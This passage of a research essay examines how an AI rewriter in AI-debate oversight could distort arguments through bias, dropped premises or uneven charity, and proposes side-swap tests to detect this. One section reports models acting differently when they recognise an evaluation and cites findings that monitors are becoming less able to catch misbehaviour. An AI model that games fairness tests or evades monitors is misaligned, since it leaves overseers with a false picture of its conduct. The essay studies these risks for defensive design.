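GPT-5 mini also added to one essay the argument that AI still struggles to interpret cues such as the weather and sudden obstacles. This supports the author's case, so in a debate the rewriter would be helping one side. The same essay concluded that the cars would hinder society more than help it. Under the minimal instruction, this became a claim that they "present serious trade-offs".

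These essays are illustrations, so they do not show how often each change occurs. But models are known to do more than an instruction requires. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models told simply to correct grammar routinely make stylistic changes along with the necessary corrections.

### When the model tries to improve the argument

A rewriter may change an argument more if it treats standardisation as a request for a better argument. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six language models to improve short argumentative texts and student essays, including those from ArgRewrite V.2. They compared the versions using 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness. They excluded two models that produced barely legible text, and based their closest analysis on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama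 3.1.

In the ArgRewrite essays, Llama 3.1 merged sentences between 5.5 and 7.8 times per essay on average, depending on the draft. Fewer than two sentences per essay had a one-to-one counterpart in the new version. The number of sentences classified as premises fell by 4.9 to 8.9. Some of those premises probably remain inside longer sentences, where the classifier can miss them because it gives each sentence a single label. The classifier's reported accuracy is also only 77%.

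Merging two claims into one sentence can make it unclear which one is in dispute, even if nothing is lost. Suppose a debater writes that a witness was drunk and, separately, that the room was dark, and the model rewrites this as "the drunk witness could not see in the dark room". If an opponent then proves the witness was sober, the judge may think both points have been answered.

Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of the rewrites and found that Llama 3.1 sometimes invented further references where the original cited sources. In a debate, an invented reference would look like the debater's own evidence, but the opponent could not challenge it, having seen only the original. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models asked to improve human writing often remove references, so a debater could also lose real evidence.

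Huber and Niklaus conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change, despite the invented references. Their automatic measures cannot settle this, because they cover sentiment, rhetorical structure and general writing quality, not whether each claim survived. Two reviewers preferred the improved text 79% of the time, and AI ratings of persuasiveness rose in nearly every comparison. This is good for essay writers, but in a debate, a rewriter that makes arguments more persuasive influences the verdict, and its effects on the two debaters may not cancel out.

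### Towards the middle or the extremes

The March 2026 paper reports a separate study of 100 people, which is often the source of the claim that language models make arguments neutral. Participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with a chatbot and some without. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy chatbot users than among people who had no chatbot.

This finding concerns writing with a model rather than editing a finished argument. Participants also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a rewriter would make a debater's stated position more neutral.

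Summaries do sometimes shift towards a neutral tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, two small Llama models and Phi-3 Mini summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. Interviews most often went from negative to neutral and reviews from positive to neutral, while complete reversals occurred in at most 4% of summaries for any model and dataset. These models are small or old by current standards, and a summary has to leave things out. A review can also sound neutral and still recommend the product, so a change of tone is not necessarily a change of position.

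Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Stance Drift*, which used newer models and a different task. (They are not the group that ran the detective-story experiment.) They told a model to argue from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on 112 debate topics. A second copy of the model then read the argument and inferred the position. GPT-5.4 recovered the two strong positions at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7% of the time and "disagree" 13.6%. It usually read these moderate positions as strong ones and almost never as neutral.

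Some of this drift came from how GPT-5.4 labelled the arguments. On one topic, nine people labelled them as moderate disagreement where GPT-5.4 labelled them as strong disagreement. But GPT-5.4 also wrote some arguments wrongly. When told to agree that people should abandon AI, it wrote 20 arguments, and most of the human readers took all 20 for disagreement. A model that rewrites arguments should make this mistake less often, because it starts from a finished argument rather than a label. The experiment is relevant here mainly because it shows that models do not always make arguments more moderate.

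Paraphrasing alone can change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 37.5–64% of single-sentence paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on the model. Most models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it.

### Current models

Some newer models may instead weaken claims when they paraphrase. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 in which models rewrote paragraphs from computer science papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed the claims in each original, then marked each one in the rewrite as kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed in scope, retracted or dropped. In a sample used to check the method, GPT-6 Astra retracted and softened more claims than the other five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking was the same when two other AI models marked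 the claims, although one of them found only a small lead for GPT-6 Astra in softening.

Claim tracking is more useful for debate than embedding distance, because it identifies what changed. Across the six models, the sample contained 11 retractions among 762 claims, or 1.4%. Suppose that rate applied to a debater whose case needs ten claims, and that retractions were independent. The chance of losing at least one would be

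1 − (1 − 11/762)¹⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

This is only an illustration, because it pools models of different ages and ignores every other kind of change. But it shows that a rewriter can preserve nearly every claim and still damage a substantial share of cases.

Models also made errors in other recent tests, which used harder tasks. Laban and colleagues asked models to make a complex edit, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files, and then reverse it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost 3–6% of the content after one edit and reversal, and about 25% after ten. Ziegenbein and colleagues found that 6.5% of GPT-5's edits to arguments, and 20.5% of Gemini 2.5's, fell below a similarity threshold based on human edits. None of these tests covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

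Clearer instructions would help. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models repairing computer code made fewer unnecessary changes when told explicitly to preserve the original. Belem and colleagues found that prompts reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them. Liu, Bien and colleagues raised the share of positions that GPT-5.4 preserved from 59.3% to 77.5% by asking the model to check its work and giving it more time to reason, but it preserved a smaller share of neutral positions.

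Designers would still need to measure the remaining error on real debate arguments and record whether each changed claim could affect the verdict.

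## Biases that favour one debater

Lost hedges and altered claims do more harm when they mostly affect one debater. Researchers have documented several kinds of favouritism in language models, but mostly in models that score or compare texts. A model that scores one side too generously may also rewrite that side's arguments more favourably, but there is little direct evidence for this.

### From scoring to rewriting

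Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine fairly small models as AI judges of summaries. Each compared a summary written by a person with one written by a model, both about 100 words long. The AI judges rarely chose the human summary, and most of them favoured the machine's more strongly when the two shared less wording. Smaller models also tended to pick whichever summary came first, while larger ones tended to pick whichever came last. Fang and colleagues also list biases reported in earlier work, towards longer answers, towards authority and towards a model's own output.

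The table shows how each bias could carry over to a rewriter. One of these biases is shared belief, a tendency to favour answers the model itself would give.

| Bias in scoring | What it could do to a rewrite |
|---|---|
| Own output | The rewriter leaves text in its own style almost untouched and reworks the other debater's, with more chances for error |
| Length | The debater who wrote more gets a fuller treatment |
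| Authority | A claim credited to a famous university stays firm, while an equally good claim from an unknown source becomes "some argue" |
| Order | The rewriter states the first argument clearly and then describes the second in the first one's terms |
| Shared belief | Claims the rewriter accepts lose their hedges, and claims it doubts gain them |

A rewriter could also fill gaps more charitably for one side when it reconstructs an argument.

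The few relevant results on rewriting are mixed. When Huber and Niklaus had models improve arguments, the models shortened long texts by 5–37% on average, depending on the collection, but made very short ones about 40% longer. The longer the original, the more of its sentences the models merged. If a rewriter did the same in a debate, a debater who wrote at length could lose separate points while a terse opponent gained detail, the opposite of what a preference for length would suggest.

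In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models favour their own drafts when revising. They offered models corrections that a program had verified as good. Models rejected corrections to their own drafts 5.1 percentage points less often than fresh models did, a difference within chance (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). The sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points, and the task was following precise instructions, where a model's opinions hardly matter.

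The tone a rewriter chooses could still influence an AI judge. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific papers while largely preserving their content. Making the English sound more or less native had no significant effect on AI reviewers under the default prompt. Changing how confident the papers sounded had a large effect, and reviewers chose one version in 36% of comparisons and the other in 4%. Human judges may react differently.

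### What happens when both sides sound alike

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether changing the style of answers removes favouritism. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an answer and gave a reason. Each model then judged between its own answer and another model's, with the passage available. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one right answer, showed each pair in both orders, and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

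Self-preference is called harmful when an AI judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. The three larger models showed this most clearly, although they were more accurate judges overall. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, but their true win rate was 66%.

Mahbub and Feng suspected that the models were recognising their own writing, so they had another model replace two words in the AI judge's answer with synonyms. This reduced harmful self-preference. In four further models, accuracy on cases where the AI judge's own answer was wrong rose by 3 to 7 points. AI judges reacted much less when the altered answer came from another model, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the synonyms had not simply made the answers worse.

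They then had each AI judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the AI judge's style. They expected this to reduce the bias further, but harmful self-preference increased. They argue that once the style is the same, the answers differ only in what they claim, and the AI judge picks the one it agrees with.

In another experiment, which complicates this account, they paired the AI judge's chosen option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with a reason written by the AI judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option, so familiar writing could outweigh their earlier answer. Weaker models became more likely to stay with their wrong answer.

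Another possible explanation for the paraphrase result is that the AI judge weakened the argument while rewriting it, since the argument supported an answer the judge had rejected. Mahbub and Feng report quality checks for the synonym replacements but not for the paraphrases. If the paraphrases were weaker, the experiment is direct evidence that an AI can distort an argument depending on which side it supports. If they were faithful, the experiment shows that a common style does not stop an AI judge from favouring what it believes, but it provides little evidence about how people would respond to the rewrites.

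In *Beyond the Surface*, by contrast, a shared style reduced self-preference, possibly because a third model did the rewriting and rewrote both answers. A rewriter may therefore be safer if it treats both sides alike and has no answer of its own in the contest, but the two experiments also used different questions and measures.

### How much of the bias is real

Researchers measure harmful self-preference on questions that the AI judge got wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this method exaggerates the bias, because a model that cannot answer a question may also judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them.

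They therefore replaced the AI judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let s(own) be the probability that the AI judge prefers its own wrong answer to a competitor's right one, and s(other) the same probability for the replacement. The self-preference that remains is

Δ = s(own) − s(other).

On QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout preferred its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time, a difference of 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B preferred their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, most of them on other tasks, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

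The bias remains clearer in some larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B kept 23.3 of its original 65.4 points and Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3 of 62.0. This supports Mahbub and Feng's finding that stronger models favour themselves more, although *Beyond the Surface* found the opposite using a different measure.

Roytburg and colleagues reran only three of Mahbub and Feng's five AI judges, leaving out Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, and do not report rerunning the paraphrase experiment. Their criticism mainly concerns the size of the original bias. Difficult questions alone cannot explain why verdicts changed after a paraphrase or a two-word replacement, because the questions stayed the same.

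The correction also removes errors that matter in debate. Llama-4-Scout still chose another model's wrong answer over the right one 28.8% of the time. Subtracting those errors makes sense when studying whether models favour themselves, but an honest debater loses whether the model favours its own answer or is mistaken about the question.

Many debate experiments, including Carro and colleagues' study of human judges, use copies of one model as both debaters. A rewriter's preference for that model's style should then help both sides about equally, while a preference for one answer helps only the debater assigned to it. A rewriter from a different model family would reduce the risk of self-preference, and perhaps of the models acting together, but it could have mistaken beliefs of its own.

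### A side-swap test

Designers can test for favouritism by giving the rewriter the same argument as if it came from each side. They change the debater's label, the order in which the rewriter reads the arguments, and the answer assigned to the debater, then compare the rewrites. Nobody appears to have run this test on a debate rewriter. The closest precedent is showing an AI judge each pair of answers in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discard the verdicts that change, and Roytburg and colleagues average over the two orders. Designers testing a rewriter should do neither, because they are trying to measure how the rewrites differ.

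Exchanging the label and the order is easy, and designers can exchange the assigned answer without changing the argument by reversing the question. An argument that Fiona was in the bedroom supports "yes" if the question is "Did Fiona take the necklace?" and "no" if it is "Is Fiona innocent?" Two labels, two positions and two questions give eight versions of each argument. Designers should test all eight, because biases can cancel out if all three features change together. For example, a rewriter might favour both Debater A and whoever comes second. If one version labels the argument as Debater A's and puts it first, and another labels it as Debater B's and puts it second, each version gains from one bias, so comparing the rewrites may reveal neither.

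Suppose designers run the test on 200 arguments and average the results for each position. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Rewriter reads it first | Rewriter reads it second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises per rewrite | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hedges kept, out of 3 in the original | 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Judges' rating of the argument, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

The rewriter gives the first argument more premises and firmer claims. If the average difference is 0.5 premises across 200 arguments, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√200 ≈ 0.14 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With only 20 arguments, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, and the designers could not rule out chance. A model can also produce different rewrites of the same input, so they should run each version several times to see how much the results vary when the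 order stays the same.

The counts alone do not show who benefits, because a lost hedge or an added premise can help or hurt a debater. The ratings can help show this if each judge sees only one version of an argument and does not know which position it came from. Designers also need to compare the rewrites with the original, because a rewriter that drops the same crucial premise from every version would pass the swap test.

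### Biases that follow the content

The test cannot detect a bias that depends on what the argument claims. Suppose the rewriter wrongly believes that Fiona is guilty. Given arguments with five premises each, it keeps all five when an argument accuses her and only three when an argument defends her. These counts stay the same in all eight versions, whatever the label, the order or the wording of the question, so the test finds no bias. Mahbub and Feng think this kind of favouritism takes over when two answers share a style.

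Exchanging the names "Fiona" and "Tom" throughout a case would reveal a bias against one of the names, because a belief based on the evidence would switch names along with the evidence, while a bias would stay with the name. Many real questions can't be tested this way. For example, exchanging the two sides of a dispute about vaccines produces a different factual claim.

For invented cases, designers could change the rewriter's belief instead of the argument. They could write one background story in which Fiona is guilty and another in which Tom is, and ask the rewriter to paraphrase the same argument after reading each. If it drops more claims when the story contradicts the argument's conclusion, its beliefs are affecting its rewrites. On real questions, designers could ask the rewriter for its answer in a separate session, then check whether arguments for the opposite answer lose more claims.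 This second comparison is weaker because the arguments on one side may be harder to paraphrase.

### When the rewriter recognises the test

A rewriter that recognises a fairness test might treat both sides more evenly than it does in real debates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is.

A model's guess about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling models they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed it substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. In one of their tests, which measured whether models respected warnings, models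 succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed this aim and 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A rewriter might similarly even out the number of premises in each argument if it suspects a bias test, or polish both arguments heavily if it suspects a writing test.

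The direction of the effect is often unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

Designers could read the rewriter's reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but this may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

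A side-swap test should be easier to disguise than a test of an AI agent, whose simulated tools may give inconsistent results. The rewriter receives only text, so designers can run each version in a separate session, mixed in with real debates. Reversed questions need particular care because an unnatural one could reveal the test.

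## Choosing and supplying premises

A reconstructed argument is harder to check against the original than a paraphrase is, because some of its sentences have no counterpart there. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had a model reconstruct 3,175 arguments from sources including debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other models. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, and about 41% of the premises were implicit. If that share held in a debate, the rewriter would supply roughly two in five of the premises the judge reads.

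### From a text to a list of premises

A rewriter has choices to make at every step of reconstructing an argument: finding the conclusion, selecting the stated premises, discarding the rest, adding implicit premises and putting the result in order.

An argument's conclusion can be hard to find even though each debater has an assigned answer, because debaters do not always state the conclusion and a single turn may argue for something narrower. One handbook passage in the 2026 collection opposes a ban on animal experiments because the experiments save lives. It never says that there should be no ban, so the researchers' system, GAAR, took that conclusion from the debate's topic. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses criticisms from peer reviews of AI papers, where the conclusion can be less obvious. One reviewer noted that a rival method often did better than the paper's own,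 which made the paper's method "slightly less impressive" but still useful. A model working without feedback presented the comparison as the conclusion, although it was the reviewer's evidence.

Selecting premises involves deciding which statements count as premises. The passage on animal experiments cites the smallpox vaccine, insulin and gene therapy for cystic fibrosis. Under GAAR's instructions, supporting examples are unnecessary, so its reconstruction mentions only "numerous medical breakthroughs". Omitting the examples is reasonable for someone studying the argument's structure, but in a debate the judge would lose the part that is easiest to check, and an opponent who disputed the insulin example would seem to be answering a claim nobody had made.

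Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let P be the stated premises, c the conclusion and ⊢ the relation "logically implies". The argument is incomplete when

P ⊬ c,

and the analyst looks for a set of implicit elements Δ such that P ∪ Δ ⊢ c. These can be missing facts or missing rules, such as a rule that experts are usually right about their own subject.

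More than one Δ can satisfy this definition, because if one set works, any stronger set that implies it also works. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier points out that one solution, which she calls the associated conditional, is always available: "if the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true". It closes the gap in any argument, but only by repeating the inference. When she tries to complete a short argument about Voltaire and common sense without it, she adds five premises and is still not sure that she has finished.

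The way premises are grouped can affect whether a conclusion follows, though their order cannot. An essay in the 2026 collection gives four numbered reasons against mandatory vaccination. GAAR's reconstruction joins them in one premise: if mandates violate bodily autonomy, corrode trust, ignore differences in individual risk and have less intrusive alternatives, then governments should reject them. If that premise is taken literally, an opponent can defeat the argument by refuting any one of the four reasons. Suppose each reason has an 80% chance of surviving the debate, independently of the others. The joined argument needs all four, which survive together 41% of the time, whereas at least one survives 99.8% of the time. The reasons may be meant to work only together, but the numbering does not settle that.

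Analysts often repeat the steps of a reconstruction, a practice known as the hermeneutic cycle. In *DeepA2* (2021), Betz and Richardson imitate it by having a model reconstruct an argument, reread the source in light of that reconstruction, and reconstruct the argument again. The second reading can correct a mistake, but it could also entrench one if the model starts with the wrong conclusion and looks for sentences that support it.

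The best choice of premises depends on the purpose. *Analysing Practical Argumentation*, a chapter by Brun and Betz, describes analysis that can establish how strong an argument is, what it assumes and which positions remain reasonable. A rewriter in a debate has the narrower job of showing the judge the argument the debater made.

### Two premises for one bridge

Suppose the question is whether a bridge was safe in June, and a debater writes:

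> The bridge passed inspection in March, so it was safe in June.

The conclusion does not follow without some assumption about how long an inspection remains a good guide. One reconstruction is:

> 1. The bridge passed inspection in March.
> 2. A bridge that passes inspection stays safe indefinitely.
> 3. Therefore, the bridge was safe in June.

Another version replaces premise 2 with "A bridge that passes inspection is normally safe for some months." Neither sentence is in the text. The table shows what an opponent would need in order to defeat each version, and adds Govier's associated conditional for comparison.

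| Supplied premise | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| A bridge that passes inspection stays safe indefinitely | Any bridge that passed an inspection and later became unsafe |
| A bridge that passes inspection is normally safe for some months | Evidence that something unusual happened to this bridge, such as flood damage in May |
| If this bridge passed inspection in March, it was safe in June | A reason to doubt this particular step |

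The sweeping premise is so weak that the opponent hardly has to argue. A remark that inspections do not last for ever, which barely touches the original argument, now refutes it. With the modest premise, the same remark achieves nothing, and an opponent who knows nothing about this bridge will probably lose. The rewriter has moved the debate from one outcome to the other while copying the debater's only stated premise correctly. (The modest version has a cost too, because "normally", like "probably", is hard to translate into logic.)

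Govier makes the same complaint about sweeping additions in general. Because they go beyond what the arguer said, they interest critics, but it may be unfair to hold the arguer to them. She regards the associated conditional as useless for criticism because it adds nothing. This is an advantage for a rewriter, since the debater takes on no new commitment. But it does little to help the judge see that the argument depends on how long an inspection stays valid, and showing such weak points is the main reason to reconstruct arguments.

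Models can easily supply premises that support a claim or undermine it. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and asked for one, two or three intermediate steps linking them. It used the same method to produce unhelpful premises, which left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. This shows that the stated premise and claim do little to constrain what a model can insert between them. The model was following instructions, so the result does not show that a rewriter would undermine a debater unprompted. The number of steps is also a choice, and each extra step gives an opponent something else to attack.

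### Charity, and who receives it

Charity means choosing the strongest sensible reading of an unclear or incomplete argument. For the bridge, a charitable rewriter would choose the modest premise. Suppose the opponent then writes, "Floodwater covered the foundations in May, so the bridge was unsafe in June." A charitable rewriter might add that floods often cause hidden damage, so a bridge is not safe until engineers have checked it. An uncharitable one might add that any bridge with its foundations under water is unsafe, which is absurd because many bridges stand in rivers.

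If the rewriter is charitable only to the first debater, the judge compares a cautious claim with a ridiculous one. Both debaters' stated premises are intact, so checking only those premises would not reveal the distortion.

A rewriter can be more charitable to one side without intending to cheat. If it believes the bridge was safe, it will probably think of plausible premises for that side more easily. Govier warns that people tend to rework an argument until they find it clear and convincing, and that the improved argument may no longer be an accurate version of the original. A side-swap test would miss this favouritism, as it misses other biases that depend on an argument's content.

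The obvious remedy, equal charity to both debaters, can help a bad argument win. Suppose the flood did damage the bridge, and the debater arguing that it was safe mentions only the inspection. The opponent replies that this debater has said nothing about what happened after March. A charitable rewriter then adds the premise "Nothing damaged the bridge between March and June" to the first debater's case. To the judge, the first debater now seems to have addressed the point, and the opponent seems to have overlooked it. The rewriter was equally willing to help the opponent, but the opponent's argument had no gap to fill. Equal charity therefore helps whichever side has left more out. If debate works as intended, that will often be the side defending the false answer.

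In *A Dialogic Exercise*, Govier sets out the disagreement behind this problem as a dialogue between two invented characters. Charmides studies arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, so he repairs them with true or plausible premises. Lysis wants to know how well a particular arguer has supported their conclusion, so he adds a premise only if there is good reason to think the arguer accepted it or was committed to it by something else they said. Govier's own view is closer to Lysis's.

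Lysis's policy suits debate better than Charmides's, although the judge's aim of finding the truth seems to favour Charmides. The judge finds the truth by seeing which debater can produce an argument that survives attack, so a debater's failure to produce one is evidence. A rewriter that repairs the argument destroys that evidence. Lysis's policy can still disadvantage honest debaters who leave out obvious steps to stay within a word limit. Designers could soften it by having the rewriter label every premise it supplies and leave a visible gap where it has no evidence of what the debater assumed. The debater can then object to a supplied premise, whereas most people who analyse arguments cannot check with the arguer.

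The 2026 paper gives some evidence that systems repair bad arguments unless their designers prevent it. GAAR checks an argument for fallacies before reconstructing it, so that it can preserve faulty inferences. Ryu and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked this step. On arguments with formal fallacies (errors in logical form), an AI judge found the reduced version more faithful in only 26% of comparisons, excluding ties. On arguments without fallacies, the figure was 44%. The researchers attribute this to the reduced version forcing invalid arguments into a valid form.

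### How faithful automatic reconstructions are

The system in *ReviewScore*, later named AAR, works in a loop. A model first copies out the reviewer's conclusion and reasons. It then reconstructs the argument, with access to the reviewed paper, and translates it into logical formulas. A program called a solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion. If they do not, the model tries again. If they do, the model translates the formulas back into ordinary language and judges whether they represent the reviewer's argument faithfully. If it decides that they do not, the loop restarts with its reasons as feedback. The loop runs at most ten times and then returns its last attempt, even if that attempt failed.

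| Measure | Single attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows from the premises | 89.5% | 100% |
| Faithfulness, as rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
| Passes both of the system's own checks | 36.9% | 93.5% |

The improvement in the human ratings is large, but a 4 on their scale still means that one or two minor details in the premises need changing. Such details can matter in a debate. A rater might well treat the difference between "safe for some months" and "safe for a year" as minor.

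*ReviewScore* also has some of the best evidence for reconstruction. People who rated whole criticisms tended to disagree when a criticism mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated false assumption. Rating one premise at a time brought AI judges' ratings closer to people's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the F1 score for spotting mistaken criticisms (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.137 to 0.466. That is still only moderate agreement, and the AI judges were checking criticisms against a paper they could read, whereas human judges in a debate often cannot check the source.

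AAR worked less well outside peer review. Its successor GAAR covers more kinds of argument, including generalisations from evidence and analogies, and replaces the single faithfulness check with three, which test whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing and whether any are unnecessary. Ryu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of reconstructions of the same argument. Leaving out ties, AAR's version beat GAAR's only 21.4% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 48.0% of its comparisons with GAAR when simply asked for a reconstruction and allowed to reason first, and GPT-5.2 won 48.8% at its highest reasoning setting. A human expert agreed with 89.5% of a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, so differences this close to even mean little. GAAR's clear advantage was in validity, as its conclusions always followed from its premises, compared with 60.8%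 of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80.8% for GPT-5.2.

A model that produces valid reconstructions more often can also produce less faithful ones. After training on GAAR's output, the small model Qwen3-8B produced valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version's reconstructions were more faithful in 64% of comparisons. Designers who choose a rewriter because its arguments always pass a logic check may therefore get one that changes the original arguments more.

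Both systems also rely on a model to decide when a reconstruction is good enough, and both checkers are instructed to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". A reconstruction can therefore pass if it is a good version of the argument, even if it is not quite the debater's version. For the final comparisons, the GAAR researchers told the AI judge not to reward a more charitable version, which makes those comparisons more informative about fidelity. But neither paper tested whether a system's reconstructions were equally charitable to two opposing arguments, which is what matters most in a debate.

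### When a decisive premise disappears

A rewriter can also change an argument without adding anything. Suppose the debater defending the bridge makes a fuller case:

> 1. The bridge passed a full inspection in March.
> 2. After a full inspection, a bridge of this type normally stays safe for a year unless something damages it.
> 3. The only event that could have damaged it before June was the flood in May.
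> 4. Divers examined the foundations after the flood and found no damage.
> 5. An examination by divers normally reveals any serious flood damage.
> 6. Therefore, the bridge was probably safe in June.

If the rewriter drops premise 4 and keeps the other four accurate, the debater appears to have brought up the flood and then failed to explain why it did no harm. Losing premise 5 would matter much less, because most judges would assume it anyway. The share of premises that survive is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

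A solver could detect that the conclusion no longer follows, but it could not restore what the debater wrote. To make the argument pass the solver's check, a model might add the premise "The flood did not damage the bridge." The judge would then see a bare assertion where the debater had offered evidence.

The reconstruction papers contain real cases of this kind. In an example from *ReviewScore*, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't establish whether its method could break down unfamiliar problems, or explain what made it combine the partial answers correctly. AAR's final reconstruction includes only the first complaint, yet Ryu and colleagues present it as a faithful example. AAR probably dropped the second complaint because it selects the smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion, and the first was enough. In a debate, an opponent who answered the first complaint would appear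 to have answered the reviewer's whole argument.

GAAR keeps any premise that appears in at least one proof, which should prevent that particular loss, but it still removes premises that its own version of the argument does not use. In one handbook passage, the author argues that a society that allows contraception should allow abortion, and that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. GAAR's first attempt included a premise about the pill but did not connect it to the conclusion, so the solver removed it. The final version therefore omits what may have been the strongest part of the author's comparison, yet the checker judged it complete.

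### Who gets left out of a summary

Nobody appears to have measured how often reconstructions omit premises that would decide a debate. Studies of summaries show which contributions models tend to leave out, although a summary has to omit far more than a reconstruction does.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. It used 4,500 human annotations of summaries to train a smaller model to score how well a summary represented a given opinion. To study minority views, it collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes had lower representation scores in every model's summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for the question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for the one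 about how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers also defined minority opinions as those whose content was unusual for their stance or topic. With this definition, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. The scores are less certain, because they come from a trained model whose correlation with human judgements was only about 0.48.

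The result for unusual content is more relevant to debate than the result for minorities, since the decisive point in a difficult debate may well be one that few people would think of, whereas the two sides have equal standing and neither has fewer speakers. The researchers also suggest that people who felt they were in a minority tended to write less confidently, which made their views easier to overlook. A rewriter that also tended to overlook less confident writing would penalise a debater for honest hedging.

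Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied material closer to AI debate. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Ordinary similarity measures did not reliably show whether a summary treated speakers fairly. In a toy example, one such measure scored a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions at 0.72 and a legitimate paraphrase at only 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model extract everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and compared that with the original speech. This let them distinguish omission, where part of the speech was missing, from misstatement, where the summary credited the speaker with something the speech did not support.

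When the models summarised a whole debate at once, most underrepresented the speakers in the middle. Phi-4 and Gemma3, the two smaller models, left out many of those speakers entirely, while speaking order had little effect on GPT-5's summaries. Dividing the work into steps reduced the bias, but telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not. In the more successful stepwise version, the model first extracted the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from each speech, then summarised each of these four categories across the debate, and finally combined those summaries.

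The stepwise method did not remove a second bias, which favoured left-of-centre parties. This bias was clear in the Claude models, but became visible in Phi-4 only after the stepwise method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The favoured parties gained mainly because the summaries included more of what they had said, not because the summaries misstated what other parties had said. The models' political leanings could explain this, but so could differences in how the parties write their speeches.

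The result on speaking order suggests that a debate rewriter should reconstruct each turn separately, so that it does not neglect the middle rounds of a long transcript. The result on parties is harder to act on, because a rewriter can favour one side even if everything it writes is accurate. Detecting this requires checking whether each claim in the debater's text reached the judge, since checking each rewritten premise against the original would not reveal omitted claims.

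## What is lost when arguments become logic

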